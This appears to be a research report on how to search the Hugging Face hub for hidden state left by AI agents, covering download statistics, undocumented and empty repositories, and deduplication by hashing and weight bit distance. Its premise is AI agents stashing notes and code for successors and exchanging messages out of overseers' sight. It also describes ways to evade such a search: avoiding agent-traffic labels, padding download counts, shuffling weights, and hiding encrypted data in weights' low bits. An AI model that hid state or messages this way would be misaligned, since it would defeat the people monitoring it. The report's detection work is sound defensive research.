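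Researchers also found a rank correlation of 0.36 between likes and downloads across a filtered set of 66,909 models. A rank correlation is 1 if the models fall in the same order by likes as by downloads, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Models with more likes therefore tend to have more downloads, but there are many exceptions. The correlation could be different for the whole hub, where most models tie at zero likes.

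Limiting a search to models without likes barely narrows it, since this excludes fewer than one in ten. A like shows that at least one account noticed the repository. That account could belong to a friend of the owner or be the owner's second account, so a like doesn't show that a stranger inspected the files.

### Coding agents as visitors

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now use the hub to search for models, upload datasets and set up Spaces for their users. Since April 2026, Hugging Face's Python library has labelled each request an agent makes through it with the agent's name, and Hugging Face publishes each agent's share of the labelled requests.

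The AI Wire, summarising the summer report, ranks Claude Code first in July with 44.4% of this traffic, after 67.8% in April and 6.4% in May, and concludes that the market has no settled leader. The April figure can't support that conclusion, because Hugging Face introduced the label on 3 April, agents began using it at different times, and the company advises starting comparisons from May. Labels that match no registered agent made up 60% of requests in May and 38% in June, so a named agent's share can also change when another developer registers its tool.

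These figures can't show how much of the hub's download traffic comes from agents. Hugging Face publishes only shares of the labelled requests, and a request may be a search or an upload. The company mentions "tens of millions of requests" in the first three months, but even 90 million would be less than two weeks of downloads for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. However, the label covers only requests made through the Python library, so the data omits agents that contact the hub directly.

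An agent with something to hide could therefore easily stay out of these statistics. The statistics also don't break traffic down by repository, so an outsider can't use them to find the repositories that agents visit. Hugging Face could learn more from its own records. It already offers organisations on its most expensive plan anonymised logs of individual requests, but only for the models and datasets they publish.

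### What a low count is worth to a searcher

Inspecting popular models first makes sense when the aim is to limit harm to the public, because malicious code in a model that almost nobody downloads puts few people at risk. In a search for hidden agent state, a repository can matter even if it is rarely used. An agent that leaves notes for a successor needs only one successful visit, which adds one download or none.

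Suppose that every repository with hidden agent state has fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A searcher can then discard the other 14.4%, and the chance that any remaining repository contains what the search is looking for rises by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.856 ≈ 1.17.

If the true share of little-used models is 55%, as in the logs, the factor is about 1.8, so even in the better case a low count less than doubles the odds. The assumption may also be false, because an agent that checks a dataset every hour passes 200 downloads in nine days, and someone who expects a search could raise the count with a short script.

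Changes over time might be more informative than totals. A searcher could save the list of models every day and track the 30-day counts. Most models lose their visitors within weeks of release, so a model with no likes or documentation that still gets a few requests every day after a year would be unusual enough to inspect. The most likely explanation, though, would be a server that somebody forgot to switch off.

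## Identifying empty and undocumented repositories

An empty repository holds no model weights. An undocumented one has no model card, or a card with no information about the model. Researchers define both terms in different ways, and nobody seems to have published the number of repositories without weights, which is the count a searcher would want most.

### Five tests

| Test | What a program checks | Published result for the whole hub |
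|---|---|---|
| No files beyond the defaults | Whether the folder has anything except .gitattributes and perhaps a README | None |
| No weight file | Whether any file has an extension such as .safetensors, .bin or .gguf | None |
| No README | Whether README.md exists | 31 to 33% of models in 2025 |
| README with only metadata | Whether any words follow the metadata block | One partial count |
| README made from a template | How much text is left after removing the template's own words | None |

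Hugging Face puts .gitattributes, a small settings file for Git, in every new repository. The first two tests concern the repository's files, and the other three concern its card, which is the README. A repository can have 16 GB of weights and no README, or a long README and nothing else.

Most published figures use the third test, which takes only one request per model. The test is lenient because it counts any README as a card, even one with a few lines of metadata and no text. The website creates such a README when an owner picks a licence while creating a repository, so the repository passes even if the owner never returns to it.

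Wu and colleagues did what the fourth test requires and counted the words in the metadata and the body separately, but only for the 66,909 fairly popular models they kept. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (González, Franch and colleagues, 2025) provides the partial count. It reports that 4,774 models, or 0.31%, had an empty card in March 2025. That seems low given that the website itself produces cards without text, so the figure may cover only completely blank files.

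### Counting repositories without weights

Several studies came close to directly counting repositories without a model file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) started with 996,939 repositories in August 2024 and kept those that contained a model file, dated from before September 2022 and had changed in 2024. Only 1,034 met all three conditions. The paper doesn't report how many repositories failed each condition, so we can't tell how many lacked a model file.

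*PickleBall* (2025), a study of unsafe model files, sorted repositories by file extension, but its last category, "other or missing", combines repositories in less common formats with those that have no model file. Wu and colleagues came closest to counting the repositories with no model file. They collected the file tree of every public model and defined a count of weight files, but they discarded small repositories before applying it. A short program run on their raw data could probably produce the missing number.

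They discarded everything under 300 MiB because repositories without model files "were often small". But most LoRA adapters and many complete models are also smaller than that, so a small repository may still contain a model. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, is one of the largest task groups on the hub according to Erfan and colleagues, and its models can be tiny. In a common student exercise, a program learns to cross a frozen lake of 16 squares with four possible moves. The finished model is a table of 64 numbers, which takes up 512 bytes.

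If every repository without weights is below the size limit, the roughly 970,000 models below that limit are an upper bound on the number of repositories without weights created before September 2025. The true number could be a small fraction of that.

Checking file extensions works better than checking size, but it still misses some models and counts some files that aren't models. Casey and colleagues used a list of 16 extensions that includes .bin and .model, although a .bin file may hold only training settings and a .model file is often a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. The list omits .gguf, which hardly mattered for repositories from before September 2022 but would make a great many newer ones look empty. It also omits .zip, the format in which a popular reinforcement-learning library saves its models.

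The surest method is to look inside the file. Casey and colleagues identified the format of each file in the repositories they kept from its first few bytes. A safetensors file, for example, begins with an 8-byte number that gives the length of a header, which lists the tables of weights by name. A program can request just this part of a large file, so it downloads a few kilobytes instead of gigabytes.

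### How many models have a card

Hugging Face doesn't require a model card, and nobody reviews a model before it becomes public. Five teams have counted the cards at different times. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used a snapshot from October 2022, and *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) used one from June 2023. González and colleagues' count is for March 2025, and Laufer and colleagues' is for an unspecified date that year. The latest count is in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026).

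| Snapshot | Public models | With a card | Models without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 74,970 | 42.8% | 42,859 |
| June 2023 | 239,422 | 52.4% | 114,003 |
| March 2025 | 1,533,973 | 68.8% | 478,125 |
| 2025 | 1.86 million | 67.0% | About 613,000 |
| 22 December 2025 | 2,305,649 | 67.3% | 753,881 |

Liang and colleagues report that 44.2% of models had cards in October 2022, but their counts, 32,111 cards among 74,970 models, give 42.8%. A total of about 72,650 models would give the higher percentage, so they may have excluded some repositories from one calculation but not the other.

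In the December figures, the 1,576,166 README files that Bajcsy and Keyrouz downloaded equal 68.4% of the number of models. This percentage overstates the share of models with a README, because some repositories have more than one and only 1,551,768 models have any.

Taraghi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that Hugging Face's new tools for writing model cards had not raised the share of models with a card. The monthly share almost never passed 60%. Later snapshots show a clearly higher share, but part of the rise may come from how the 2023 study counted cards. It counted models whose card field in the API was not empty. That field holds the metadata, so a model whose README had text but no metadata block was probably counted as having no card.

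The share of models with a card seems to have stopped rising in 2025. Between the March and December snapshots the hub gained about 772,000 models, and the number without a card grew by about 276,000, or 36% of the gain. The two teams may have counted slightly differently, and deletions affect both numbers. Since October 2022 the share of models without a card has fallen from 57% to 33%, but their number has risen more than seventeenfold. If the December share still held in August 2026, about 970,000 public models had no card.

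### What the cards contain

The typical card is short. Laufer and colleagues found a median of 238 words and a mean of 436 across 1,247,149 cards. The shortest has 11 characters, and the longest has 18.3 million, or about 2.8 million words. The longest card adds only two words to the mean, so the gap between mean and median must come from a large number of long cards.

A card of 2.8 million words is too long to have been written by hand. It averages about 6.5 characters per word, which is consistent with text or columns of numbers, so it may be a training log or a dataset saved under the wrong name.

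Bajcsy and Keyrouz found 14 README files larger than 1 MB in December 2025. Together they took up 56.52 GB, an average of 4 GB each. These files contain model weights, apparently uploaded as README.md by mistake.

Simple tests fail on such a repository. A program that looks for weight extensions may report no weights, and one that looks for a README will report a card. The repository's file sizes make it easy to spot, but smaller contents would stand out less, and a README just under 1 MB can still hold more than 300 pages of notes. The other 1,576,152 files total 4.92 GB and average about one page each. Downloading them is slow, but an ordinary laptop can then scan them all for text that doesn't belong in a model card.

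Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words across all cards, excluding common English words such as "the", and found that the most frequent were "information", "needed", "model" and "optional". Unfilled templates are the obvious explanation, because Hugging Face's standard template puts "More Information Needed" in its unfilled fields and marks several of them "optional". However, word totals don't show how many cards contain unfilled templates.

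They mainly wanted to compare the cards with a draft documentation standard from a consortium led by NIST, the US standards institute. They pooled the words of all the cards and calculated a cosine similarity of 0.447 with the draft, on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). The paper describes this as an alignment of about 45 degrees, but a cosine of 0.447 corresponds to about 63 degrees. It also lists 28 words from the draft that supposedly appear in no card on the hub, among them "base", "number" and "available". That can't be right for more than 1.5 million cards, many of which name a base model, so the word matching must have gone wrong. A similarity score for the pooled text also can't show which individual models are undocumented.

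González and colleagues compared model cards with each other. They represented each card by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and treated two cards as near-identical when their cosine similarity reached 0.99. After removing obvious false matches, they found that only 52.11% of the models whose documentation mentioned a software-engineering task had a card of their own. One image model's card had 715 near-copies. Some of these belong to variants of the same model, and others to users who re-uploaded someone else's model along with its card. A searcher could get the count missing from the last row of the table of tests by comparing cards with a blank template in the same way.

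Software also fills in parts of cards that otherwise look complete. In 2022, only 639 of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues studied had a section on environmental impact, and training tools had copied 542 of those sections word for word from their templates. About 74% of cards had a training section, which software can often write, but only 17% covered the model's limitations, which takes some thought.

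### Documentation and use

Heavily used models almost always have a model card. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found one for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. In October 2022, only a minority of models had cards, but those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

The same is true of the metadata fields that owners can fill in on a model card. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 7.1% of 1.92 million models had a training dataset listed in August 2025. Erfan and colleagues put the share at 39.4% among models with more than 100 downloads. The broadest figure for licences comes from *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), which found a declared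 licence for 128,157 of 317,133 models (40.4%).

| What the owner provides | Broadest sample | Models with more than 100 downloads | 500 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | 67.3% | Not given | 99.6% |
| Licence in the metadata | 40.4% | 73.1% | 85.0% |
| Training dataset in the metadata | 7.1% | 39.4% | Not given |

A model can name a licence in its metadata without including a licence file. Jewitt and colleagues examined 6,664 models that working applications on GitHub load, and 93.4% had no LICENSE file, so a missing file is normal even for models that people rely on. The same audit reports that 18.4% of the models had no README. This is hard to reconcile with the sampling method. The researchers selected models through datasets or base models named in metadata, which is normally in the README. Some of the "missing" READMEs may be files that their program failed to fetch.

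Erfan and colleagues ran a tool that turns each model's public information into a standard inventory. Only 211 of 97,940 inventories (0.2%) had a meaningful description instead of a placeholder. That share seems too low for fairly popular models, so the tool probably fails to extract most usable descriptions. Its overall completeness score, in contrast, overstates documentation. No model scored below 46.6 out of 100 because the tool can always fill in basics such as the name and version, so a repository with no real documentation would still score about half.

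Good documentation may also attract users. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation and compared their weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the 42 rose moderately. Someone who wants to keep visitors away from a repository therefore has a reason to omit the card, but so does someone who doesn't care whether strangers use a test upload.

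Within the top 500, the amount of documentation no longer follows popularity. Chae and colleagues counted terms related to safety and governance in each card and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google used many such terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few.

### Three hard cases

A repository that contains an 84 MB adapter, its configuration file and no README is undocumented but not empty by these tests. Its files may still provide more information than many model cards do, because a LoRA adapter's configuration normally gives the base model, the rank of the added matrices and the parts of the model they change. A searcher can therefore learn what the adapter fits without downloading the weights. The purpose of the extra training remains unknown, and a card might have misstated it even if there were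 one.

The second repository has a card with a results table and training settings, but no other files. Perhaps a training tool wrote the card and the upload of the weights then failed. Or the owner may have deleted the weights to save space, in which case an earlier commit may still contain them. *PickleBall* gives an innocent explanation for some repositories like this one, whose cards include instructions for loading the model through another organisation's software. A census should count all such repositories as empty and documented, and a searcher should check the commit history before moving on.

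In the third case, somebody uses a model repository as general storage for logs, recordings or text files. The repository contains no weights, so it counts as empty even if it holds 50 GB. This is the definition's worst failure for anyone looking for agent state, because an agent that saved its notes and code would create this kind of repository, and a searcher who skips "empty" repositories to save time would miss it. Repositories that have files beyond the defaults but no weights need their own category.

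A file in a recognised weight format can contain more than weights. Pickle, an older format for saving Python objects, can include instructions that run when somebody opens the file. *PickleBall* examined 1,426 repositories with pickled models and found 219 with contents that a strict, weights-only loader rejects. Most of these contents are probably harmless leftovers from how developers saved their models. But such a file could also contain a program that an agent needs, and a census would record the file as an ordinary model.

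### Using missing documentation in a search

Suppose first that every repository with hidden agent state lacks a card. Discarding all models that have one would then improve the odds for each remaining repository by a factor of

1 ÷ 0.327 ≈ 3.1.

That is better than the factor of 1.17 for a low download count, but it leaves about 970,000 repositories to search. The assumption is also doubtful, because common upload tools write a card automatically. If only half of the hidden repositories lack a card, the factor falls to about 1.5, and if a third do, it falls to 1, which is no gain. Below a third, searching only models without cards would be worse than picking models at random.

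The searcher also cannot multiply this factor by the one for low downloads. Models without cards get few downloads as a group, so the two filters remove many of the same repositories.

A mismatch between the card and the files is probably a better reason to open a repository. For example, the card may describe an 8-billion-parameter model when the repository holds only 40 KB of text, or the README may be several hundred times the usual length. A program can find most of these cases from the file trees and cards that a full census already collects. Nobody has published how common they are, so the first person to search this way would have to count them to find out whether there are few enough to read.

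## Finding duplicates and near-duplicates

Much of the content on a model hub is repeated. People re-upload popular models without changing them, save several versions of a model during training, and publish fine-tunes whose weights barely differ from the base model's. An exact duplicate is a file that is byte-for-byte identical to one in another repository. A near-duplicate shares most but not all of its content with another file.

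A searcher who can recognise duplicates and near-duplicates avoids reading the same material repeatedly. A program can compare whole files, pieces of files or individual weights. Comparing smaller pieces finds more repetition but takes more work.

### Hashing whole files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Identical files always get the same fingerprint, and nobody has found two different files that share one under SHA-256, the function hubs use for large files. A program can therefore find exact duplicates by comparing fingerprints, even when the files have different names.

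Comparing file fingerprints takes an outsider far fewer resources than any other method, because it needs no downloads. But it misses any copy that somebody has altered, even slightly. The header of a safetensors file has room for free text, and changing one letter there changes the fingerprint even though every weight stays the same.

Wang, Lan and colleagues, in *ZipLLM* (2026), compared the fingerprints of model files across all of Hugging Face's public models as of March 2025.

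| What they counted | Total | Duplicates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 5,688,779 | 1,182,818 | 20.8% |
| Storage | 11.89 PB | 0.97 PB | 8.2% |
| Repositories with at least one duplicate file | About 1.53 million | 506,337 | 33.2% |

The duplicate count seems to include only the extra copies of each file, so a file that appears in five repositories counts as four duplicates. Deleting all the duplicates would leave about 4.5 million different files.

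The share of storage is much lower than the share of files because the duplicates are smaller than average:

0.97 PB ÷ 1,182,818 ≈ 0.82 GB per duplicate, and

10.92 PB ÷ 4,505,961 ≈ 2.42 GB per remaining file.

Many duplicates are copies of complete models, but others are probably shared parts such as tokenizer files, which take up a few megabytes and lower the average size.

The share of repositories is higher because a repository counts if it contains even one duplicate, so the 33.2% doesn't mean that a third of the hub consists of copies. The affected repositories contain 2.3 duplicates each on average. If the 1.18 million duplicates were spread out at one per repository, they would affect 78% of the hub's repositories.

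The count also leaves out most small files. It averages 3.7 files per repository, while *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (Su, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports 75,871 files in 8,238 repositories in October 2022, an average of 9.2. More than 40% of those files were .json files, which mostly hold settings.

Nobody seems to have published a duplicate count for small files, although an agent's notes would be among them. Git gives each small file a fingerprint too, so an outsider could make the count from the file trees. A standard configuration file may recur thousands of times, while a page of notes probably appears once, so discarding every text file with a common fingerprint would leave the ones that somebody wrote for that repository.

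### Hashing chunks

A program can find repetition inside files that aren't identical by cutting them into chunks and hashing each one. If the chunks are cut at fixed intervals, inserting ten bytes at the start of a file shifts everything after them by ten bytes, so none of the later chunks match the old ones.

Content-defined chunking avoids this by setting the boundaries according to the file's contents. The program slides a small window along the file and computes a number from the bytes inside it. Whenever the number meets a fixed rule, such as ending in 16 zeros in binary, the program ends the chunk. The ten inserted bytes change the first chunk, but once the window has passed them, the program computes the same numbers as before, so the later boundaries and chunks are unchanged.

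If a chunk ends wherever 16 bits of the rolling hash are all zero, a boundary occurs about once in 65,536 byte positions, so chunks average 64 KB. Hugging Face's storage system uses chunks of about that size, or roughly 16,000 per gigabyte.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 3,048 language models that take up 43.19 TB, and compared it with hashing larger pieces.

| Piece that gets a fingerprint | Different pieces in the sample | Data removed as duplicate | Index needed for 17 PB of models |
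|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 12,465 | 3.2% | 0.3 GB |
| Layer | 96,643 | 5.4% | 2.4 GB |
| Tensor | 923,384 | 8.3% | 22 GB |
| Chunk | 520,551,953 | 14.8% | 12,505 GB |

Chunking finds the most repetition, but it needs a very large index of fingerprints. At 64 bytes per entry, an index for the 17 PB that Hugging Face stored in 2024 would fill the memory of at least 33 large servers. Chunking is also slow, because a program has to read each file from the beginning to find the chunk boundaries. Wang and colleagues measured chunking at 2,560 MB per second on a 96-core machine, compared with 39,690 MB per second for hashing tensors.

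That difference in speed matters less to an outsider, who has to download the files first. Downloading the March 2025 total of 11.89 PB over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 110 days, and the machine could chunk the data faster than it came in. Hugging Face already has the chunks, so it could run such a comparison with far less work than anyone else.

### Hashing tensors

A tensor is a block of weights, such as one of the 4,096 by 4,096 tables described earlier. The headers of safetensors and GGUF files give each tensor's position, so a program can hash each one without searching for boundaries.

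Fingerprinting each tensor separately finds matches that whole-file hashing misses. A model still matches its original on every tensor even if its header has changed or its owner has repacked four files into one. If somebody trained only the last few layers, the fingerprints of all the other layers still match, and a searcher knows which part to look at.

Changing a single number in a tensor changes the tensor's fingerprint. This most often affects the embedding table, which has a row for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Fine-tuners often add a few rows, after which the whole table no longer matches the original, although chunking would still match most of it. Hashing by layer misses more duplicates, because a layer contains several tensors and a change to any of them changes the hash of the whole layer.

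Tensor deduplication did almost as well as chunk deduplication in an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (2025). On 1,742 models, it removed 11.1% of the data, compared with 12.1% for chunks. In the final version, it removes little more than half as much as chunk deduplication, probably because the larger sample has a different mix of models, with far more from the Llama 3.1 family. The final text still describes the two methods as performing about equally well, which was true only of the earlier results.

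The hub-wide counts are the same in both versions. The final text omits the forecast of an exabyte by the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues' slides for their 2026 conference talk move that forecast to 2027 and put current storage above 77 PB, but don't specify what that figure includes.

### Why published savings range from 3% to 50%

| Source | Sample | Pieces compared | Duplicate share of the data |
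|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3,048 language models | Whole files | 3.2% |
| Su and colleagues | 900 models from October 2022 | "Layers" | 5.72% |
| Wang and colleagues | All public models, March 2025 | Whole files | 8.2% |
| Su and colleagues | The same 900 models | Chunks | 8.22% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 3,048 models | Chunks | 14.8% |
| Hugging Face, early report | Best case | Chunks | "Up to" 50% |

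The gap between 3.2% and 8.2% is the most surprising one here, because the same team used the same method for both figures. Sampling probably explains most of it. Suppose a file exists in exactly two repositories, and a researcher picks one repository in 500 at random. If one copy is in the sample, the other has only a 0.2% chance of being there too, so the file nearly always looks unique. A small sample finds files with hundreds of copies and files repeated within one repository, but misses most other duplicates.

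The 3,048 models are about one in 500 of the hub. They all come from eight well-known families, which makes matches more likely than in a random sample, but apparently still too rare to show how much of the hub is duplicated. The sample also leaves out repositories that contain only LoRA adapters. It is therefore better to measure duplication across the whole hub, which for whole files requires only requesting the file trees.

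The same problem affects the 900 models, which are about 1% of the hub in October 2022. Su and colleagues chose them to balance the types of model, with 300 for language and 150 each for audio, images, mixed media and unlabelled tasks. This makes two descendants of one base model less likely to both be in the sample. Nearly all the weights are in a 4-byte format that is no longer commonly used for large language models.

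Their "layers" are also closer to single tensors than to layers as Wang and colleagues use the term. The 900 models have 248,545 of them, an average of 276 per model, and one common size is 2.25 MB, exactly the size of a 768 by 768 table of 4-byte weights (with 1 MB as 1,048,576 bytes). The 5.72% should therefore be compared with the later study's 8.3% for tensors, not its 5.4% for layers.

Among the 900 models, hashing smaller pieces barely helped. Fixed chunks of 4 KB removed 7.50% of the data, fixed chunks of 512 bytes removed 7.95%, and content-defined chunks removed 8.22%. The gain from fixed 512-byte chunks to content-defined chunks is so small that inserted bytes can't be a big problem in model files.

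Hugging Face's figure describes a favourable case. In the company's example, chunking reduced a repository from 191 GB to 97 GB, a saving of 49%. The repository contains many quantized versions of one model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Different quantization recipes often store some tensors at the same precision, so those tensors are identical in several files. When Wang and colleagues ran their own programs on the repository, deduplicating by chunk and by tensor each reduced it to 93 GB. Most repositories don't hold twenty versions of the same model, so deduplication is unlikely to halve the size of the whole hub.

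### Comparing weights bit by bit

All the methods so far depend on some piece of the data being identical. Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly, so that no tensors and hardly any chunks match even though the two models are related.

Su and colleagues looked for such similarity and found almost none beyond exact duplicates. They hashed every 32nd weight in each chunk and compared the hashes. With 512-byte chunks, 7.98% of the data was similar by this test, but 7.95% was exactly duplicated. The test still requires the selected weights to be identical, so it would miss a fine-tune that slightly changes all of them. The result therefore shows only that few chunks are partly identical.

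Bit distance, the measure that Wang and colleagues propose, works without exact matches. It is the average number of differing bits per weight:

D(w, ŵ) = (1/n) × Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ)

Here n is the number of weights in each model, wᵢ and ŵᵢ are the two models' weights at position i, and H is the number of bits in which those weights differ. The sum runs over all n positions.

Most large language models use a format called BF16, which has 16 bits per weight. The first bit is the sign, the next eight (the exponent) set the rough size of the number, and the last seven (the mantissa) give its finer digits. Here are two weights from a worked example in the paper, with their decimal values added:

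| | Base model | Fine-tune | Differing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 1 01111000 1111110 (−0.01550) | 1 01111000 1111001 (−0.01520) | 3 |
| Second weight | 0 01111000 1110011 (0.01483) | 0 01111000 1101110 (0.01453) | 4 |

If these were the only weights in the models, the bit distance would be

(3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5.

Each weight changed by about 2%, and its sign and exponent stayed the same. According to Wang and colleagues, this is typical of fine-tunes, whose weights differ from the base model's mostly in the last bits and almost never in sign.

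In two unrelated models, the sign bit and the seven mantissa bits each differ about half the time by chance, which gives about 4 differing bits per weight. Exponent differences add to this, and Wang and colleagues found distances above 6 between models from different families.

Bit distance isn't a reliable measure of how much a single weight has changed. The step from 0.01556 to 0.015625 is the smallest BF16 allows at that point, but it flips all seven mantissa bits and one exponent bit because it crosses a power of two. Over billions of weights, such jumps average out.

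### Does the threshold work?

Wang and colleagues computed the bit distance between 311 models from four families: Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They drew a line between each pair of models whose distance was below a fixed threshold. The families appeared as dense clusters with few lines between them, although the program had no information about which models were derived from which.

When sorting new models, two models count as the same family if the distance between them is below the recommended threshold of 4. This rule classifies 93.5% of pairs correctly. A set of 311 models has 48,205 possible pairs, so if the same accuracy held for all of them, about 3,100 would be classified wrongly.

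The threshold of 4 seems too low given the paper's own estimate of the distances within a family. To make that estimate, Wang and colleagues drew 100,000 random weights, added random changes of the size they had seen in fine-tunes, and counted the flipped bits. The expected distances ran from 3.5 to 6. Most of that range is above the threshold, so a fine-tune with a distance of 5 would count as unrelated to its own base model.

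An appendix to the same paper gives the range as 1.5 to 6, using slightly different assumptions about the base weights. Just over half of that range is below the threshold of 4, but a fine-tune with a distance between 4 and 6 would still count as unrelated. Neither range can cover every fine-tune, because an unchanged model has a distance of 0.

The simulation probably exaggerates the distances. Its largest changes are about the same size as the weights themselves, which would be a drastic fine-tune. According to the slides for the conference talk, most weights don't change at all in the Llama 3.1 fine-tunes examined. If most real fine-tunes have distances well below 4, the threshold can be accurate despite the theory.

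Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of 4 instead of 6 to keep Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 apart. These count as separate families, but the distance between them is only about 4, so a higher threshold would merge them. Someone searching for hidden files needs to know whether a model comes from any known model, much more than which of two Llama versions it comes from. A higher threshold might therefore suit that search better, though someone would have to test it.

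The method is more limited than the 93.5% suggests. It can only compare models whose tensors have the same shapes, order and number format, so it can't directly compare a quantized version with its original. Some publishers also rename or reorder tensors, which then have to be realigned before the comparison works. Someone who wanted to disguise a copy could also shuffle the units inside each layer, along with the weights that connect to them. The model would work exactly as before, but its bit distance from the original would be that of an unrelated model.

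Comparing every model with every other is impractical because 1.53 million models make more than a trillion pairs. A program can rule out most candidates by their tensor shapes, and Wang and colleagues say that fewer than five comparisons per model are often enough. Each comparison normally needs the full weights. To save time, a searcher could fetch and compare a single 34 MB tensor from each of two 16 GB models, but different models could look identical if fine-tuning left that tensor unchanged.

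### Declared base models and family trees

The easiest way to learn a model's origin is to read what its owner declared. The hub's base-model tag also records whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge (a model made by combining the weights of several others).

Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees from their 1.86 million models. One tree starts with a Granite 3.1 model from IBM and has 147 members. IBM's model has 18 children, 5 of them fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have descendants, which extend the tree to five generations. Other families are far larger. The model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

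In early 2025, Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 language models on the hub that had been fine-tuned from other models. These made up 99.64% of the hub's language models and 99.22% of the storage for language models. But only 29.6% of the 1.92 million models of all kinds in Jewitt and colleagues' August 2025 data declared a base model.

These two results are closer than they look. If 447,457 is 99.64% of the total, the total is about 449,000, which leaves only some 1,600 base models. But the hub had about 1.53 million models at the time, and hundreds of thousands of the others list no base model. Counting the language models among them as base models would surely have given far more than 1,600, so the count seems to cover only families that could be identified from metadata. The 447,457 fine-tunes are 29.3% of the whole hub, almost the same share as in the later data.

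About 30% of models declare a parent, and the ancestry of the other 70% is unknown. Some are original work, such as small models trained from scratch in a class, and others are fine-tunes whose owners didn't fill in the field. Laufer and colleagues found that models with family ties nearly always have a card, while models without ties lack one much more often. This is expected, since the declaration is normally part of the card.

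Some declarations are too vague to identify the base model. Qwen has separate base versions for mathematics, programming and images, and uploaders often don't specify on their cards which one they used. When Wang and colleagues compressed fine-tunes by storing only their differences from a base model, Qwen's descendants shrank much less than those of most other families, because the program often had the wrong base or none.

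Laufer and colleagues found that a fine-tune's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of pairs, and its stated task differed in 23%. Two fine-tunes of the same model resembled each other in their metadata more than either resembled its parent. One likely reason is that fine-tuners use the same few training tools, which write the same tags and standard sentences. To judge whether a fine-tune's page is unusual, a searcher should therefore compare it with other fine-tunes of the same model, because nearly all of them look sparse next to the original.

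An uploader can name a popular model as the base of one that doesn't derive from it. Bit distance helps check the declared base. If a supposed fine-tune has tensors of the right shapes but a distance above 6, it was either very heavily retrained or is not a descendant of that base.

### What remains to inspect

A searcher needs to inspect only one copy of each set of exact duplicates. If a searcher finds a 16 GB file harmless, any other file with the same fingerprint is harmless too, whoever uploaded it. How much this shortens a search depends on how many distinct files remain.

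A searcher can use a fingerprint to rule out a file, but not the rest of the repository. Suppose an agent runs on an unmodified public model, and somebody has stored a copy of the weights together with 30 KB of code and notes. The fingerprint identifies the weights, so the searcher can ignore those 16 GB and read only the 30 KB. A searcher who skipped the whole repository as a known duplicate would miss the code and notes.

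Duplicates could help find hidden state. Someone who wants saved state to survive might put copies in several places, and all the copies will have the same fingerprint unless they encrypt each one differently. A file that matches no known release but appears under four unrelated accounts might be worth checking, although students using the same course materials would produce the same pattern.

A near-duplicate needs further checking because the difference between the two files could be what somebody wanted to hide. A program can isolate the difference with the XOR operation, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. For the first weight in the example above, the result is thirteen zeros followed by three ones. Comparing a fine-tune with its base model this way produces mostly zeros, which compress well. Wang and colleagues combined this method with the removal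 of duplicate files and tensors and reduced the storage for their sample by 54%.

That result is very useful to a storage company but less so to a searcher. If a 16 GB fine-tune shrinks by half, the remaining 8 GB of differences are no easier to read than the original weights. They show where the model changed and by how much, but not what it learned.

The differences could also contain ordinary data. Somebody could overwrite the last bit of every weight in an 8-billion-parameter model with a message, which makes room for

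8,000,000,000 bits ÷ 8 = 1,000,000,000 bytes, or 1 GB.

This is four times the estimated 240 MB of messages that the agents exchanged in July 2026. No weight would change by more than 0.8%, so the model would probably still work. If the message was encrypted, about half of the last bits would flip, giving a bit distance of 0.5. This is below the threshold of 4, so the altered model would be classed as an ordinary member of the family.

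A closer look would reveal this version, because it changes only the last bit of a weight, while an ordinary fine-tune changes several of the lower bits. A searcher could test for that pattern in every near-duplicate with a known base model. Someone more careful could write the message only into weights that a real fine-tune had already changed, which leaves less room but is much harder to detect.

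Adapters usually have no original to subtract, because each one is a set of new tables. Wang and colleagues left them out of their final sample because their structure varies so much. In the earlier sample, 388 of 1,742 repositories (22%) were adapters, averaging about 52 MB. Whole-file hashing can still find exact copies of an adapter, but if the fingerprint is new, the searcher has to examine the whole file.

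## Telling dormant and abandoned repositories from finished ones

A dormant repository has had no new commits for a stated period, such as six months. It is abandoned if its owner has also stopped maintaining it and no longer takes responsibility for it. A program can detect dormancy from commit dates. Abandonment is harder to establish because it depends on how the owner would respond to a fault report, and most models have never received one.

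A lack of updates alone is weak evidence that a repository has been abandoned, because most models need no changes after upload. A student who uploads a finished exercise has no reason to change it, and weights keep working as long as software can read their format. Developers who improve a model often publish the new version in a separate repository and leave the old one unchanged.

| Case | Commits | Downloads | Owner |
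|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and used | None for months or years | Continue | Answers questions, or has none to answer |
| Finished and unused | None for months or years | Few or none | Gets no questions |
| Abandoned | None for months or years | Any number | Leaves faults and requests unanswered |
| Deleted | History no longer visible | None | May be active elsewhere |

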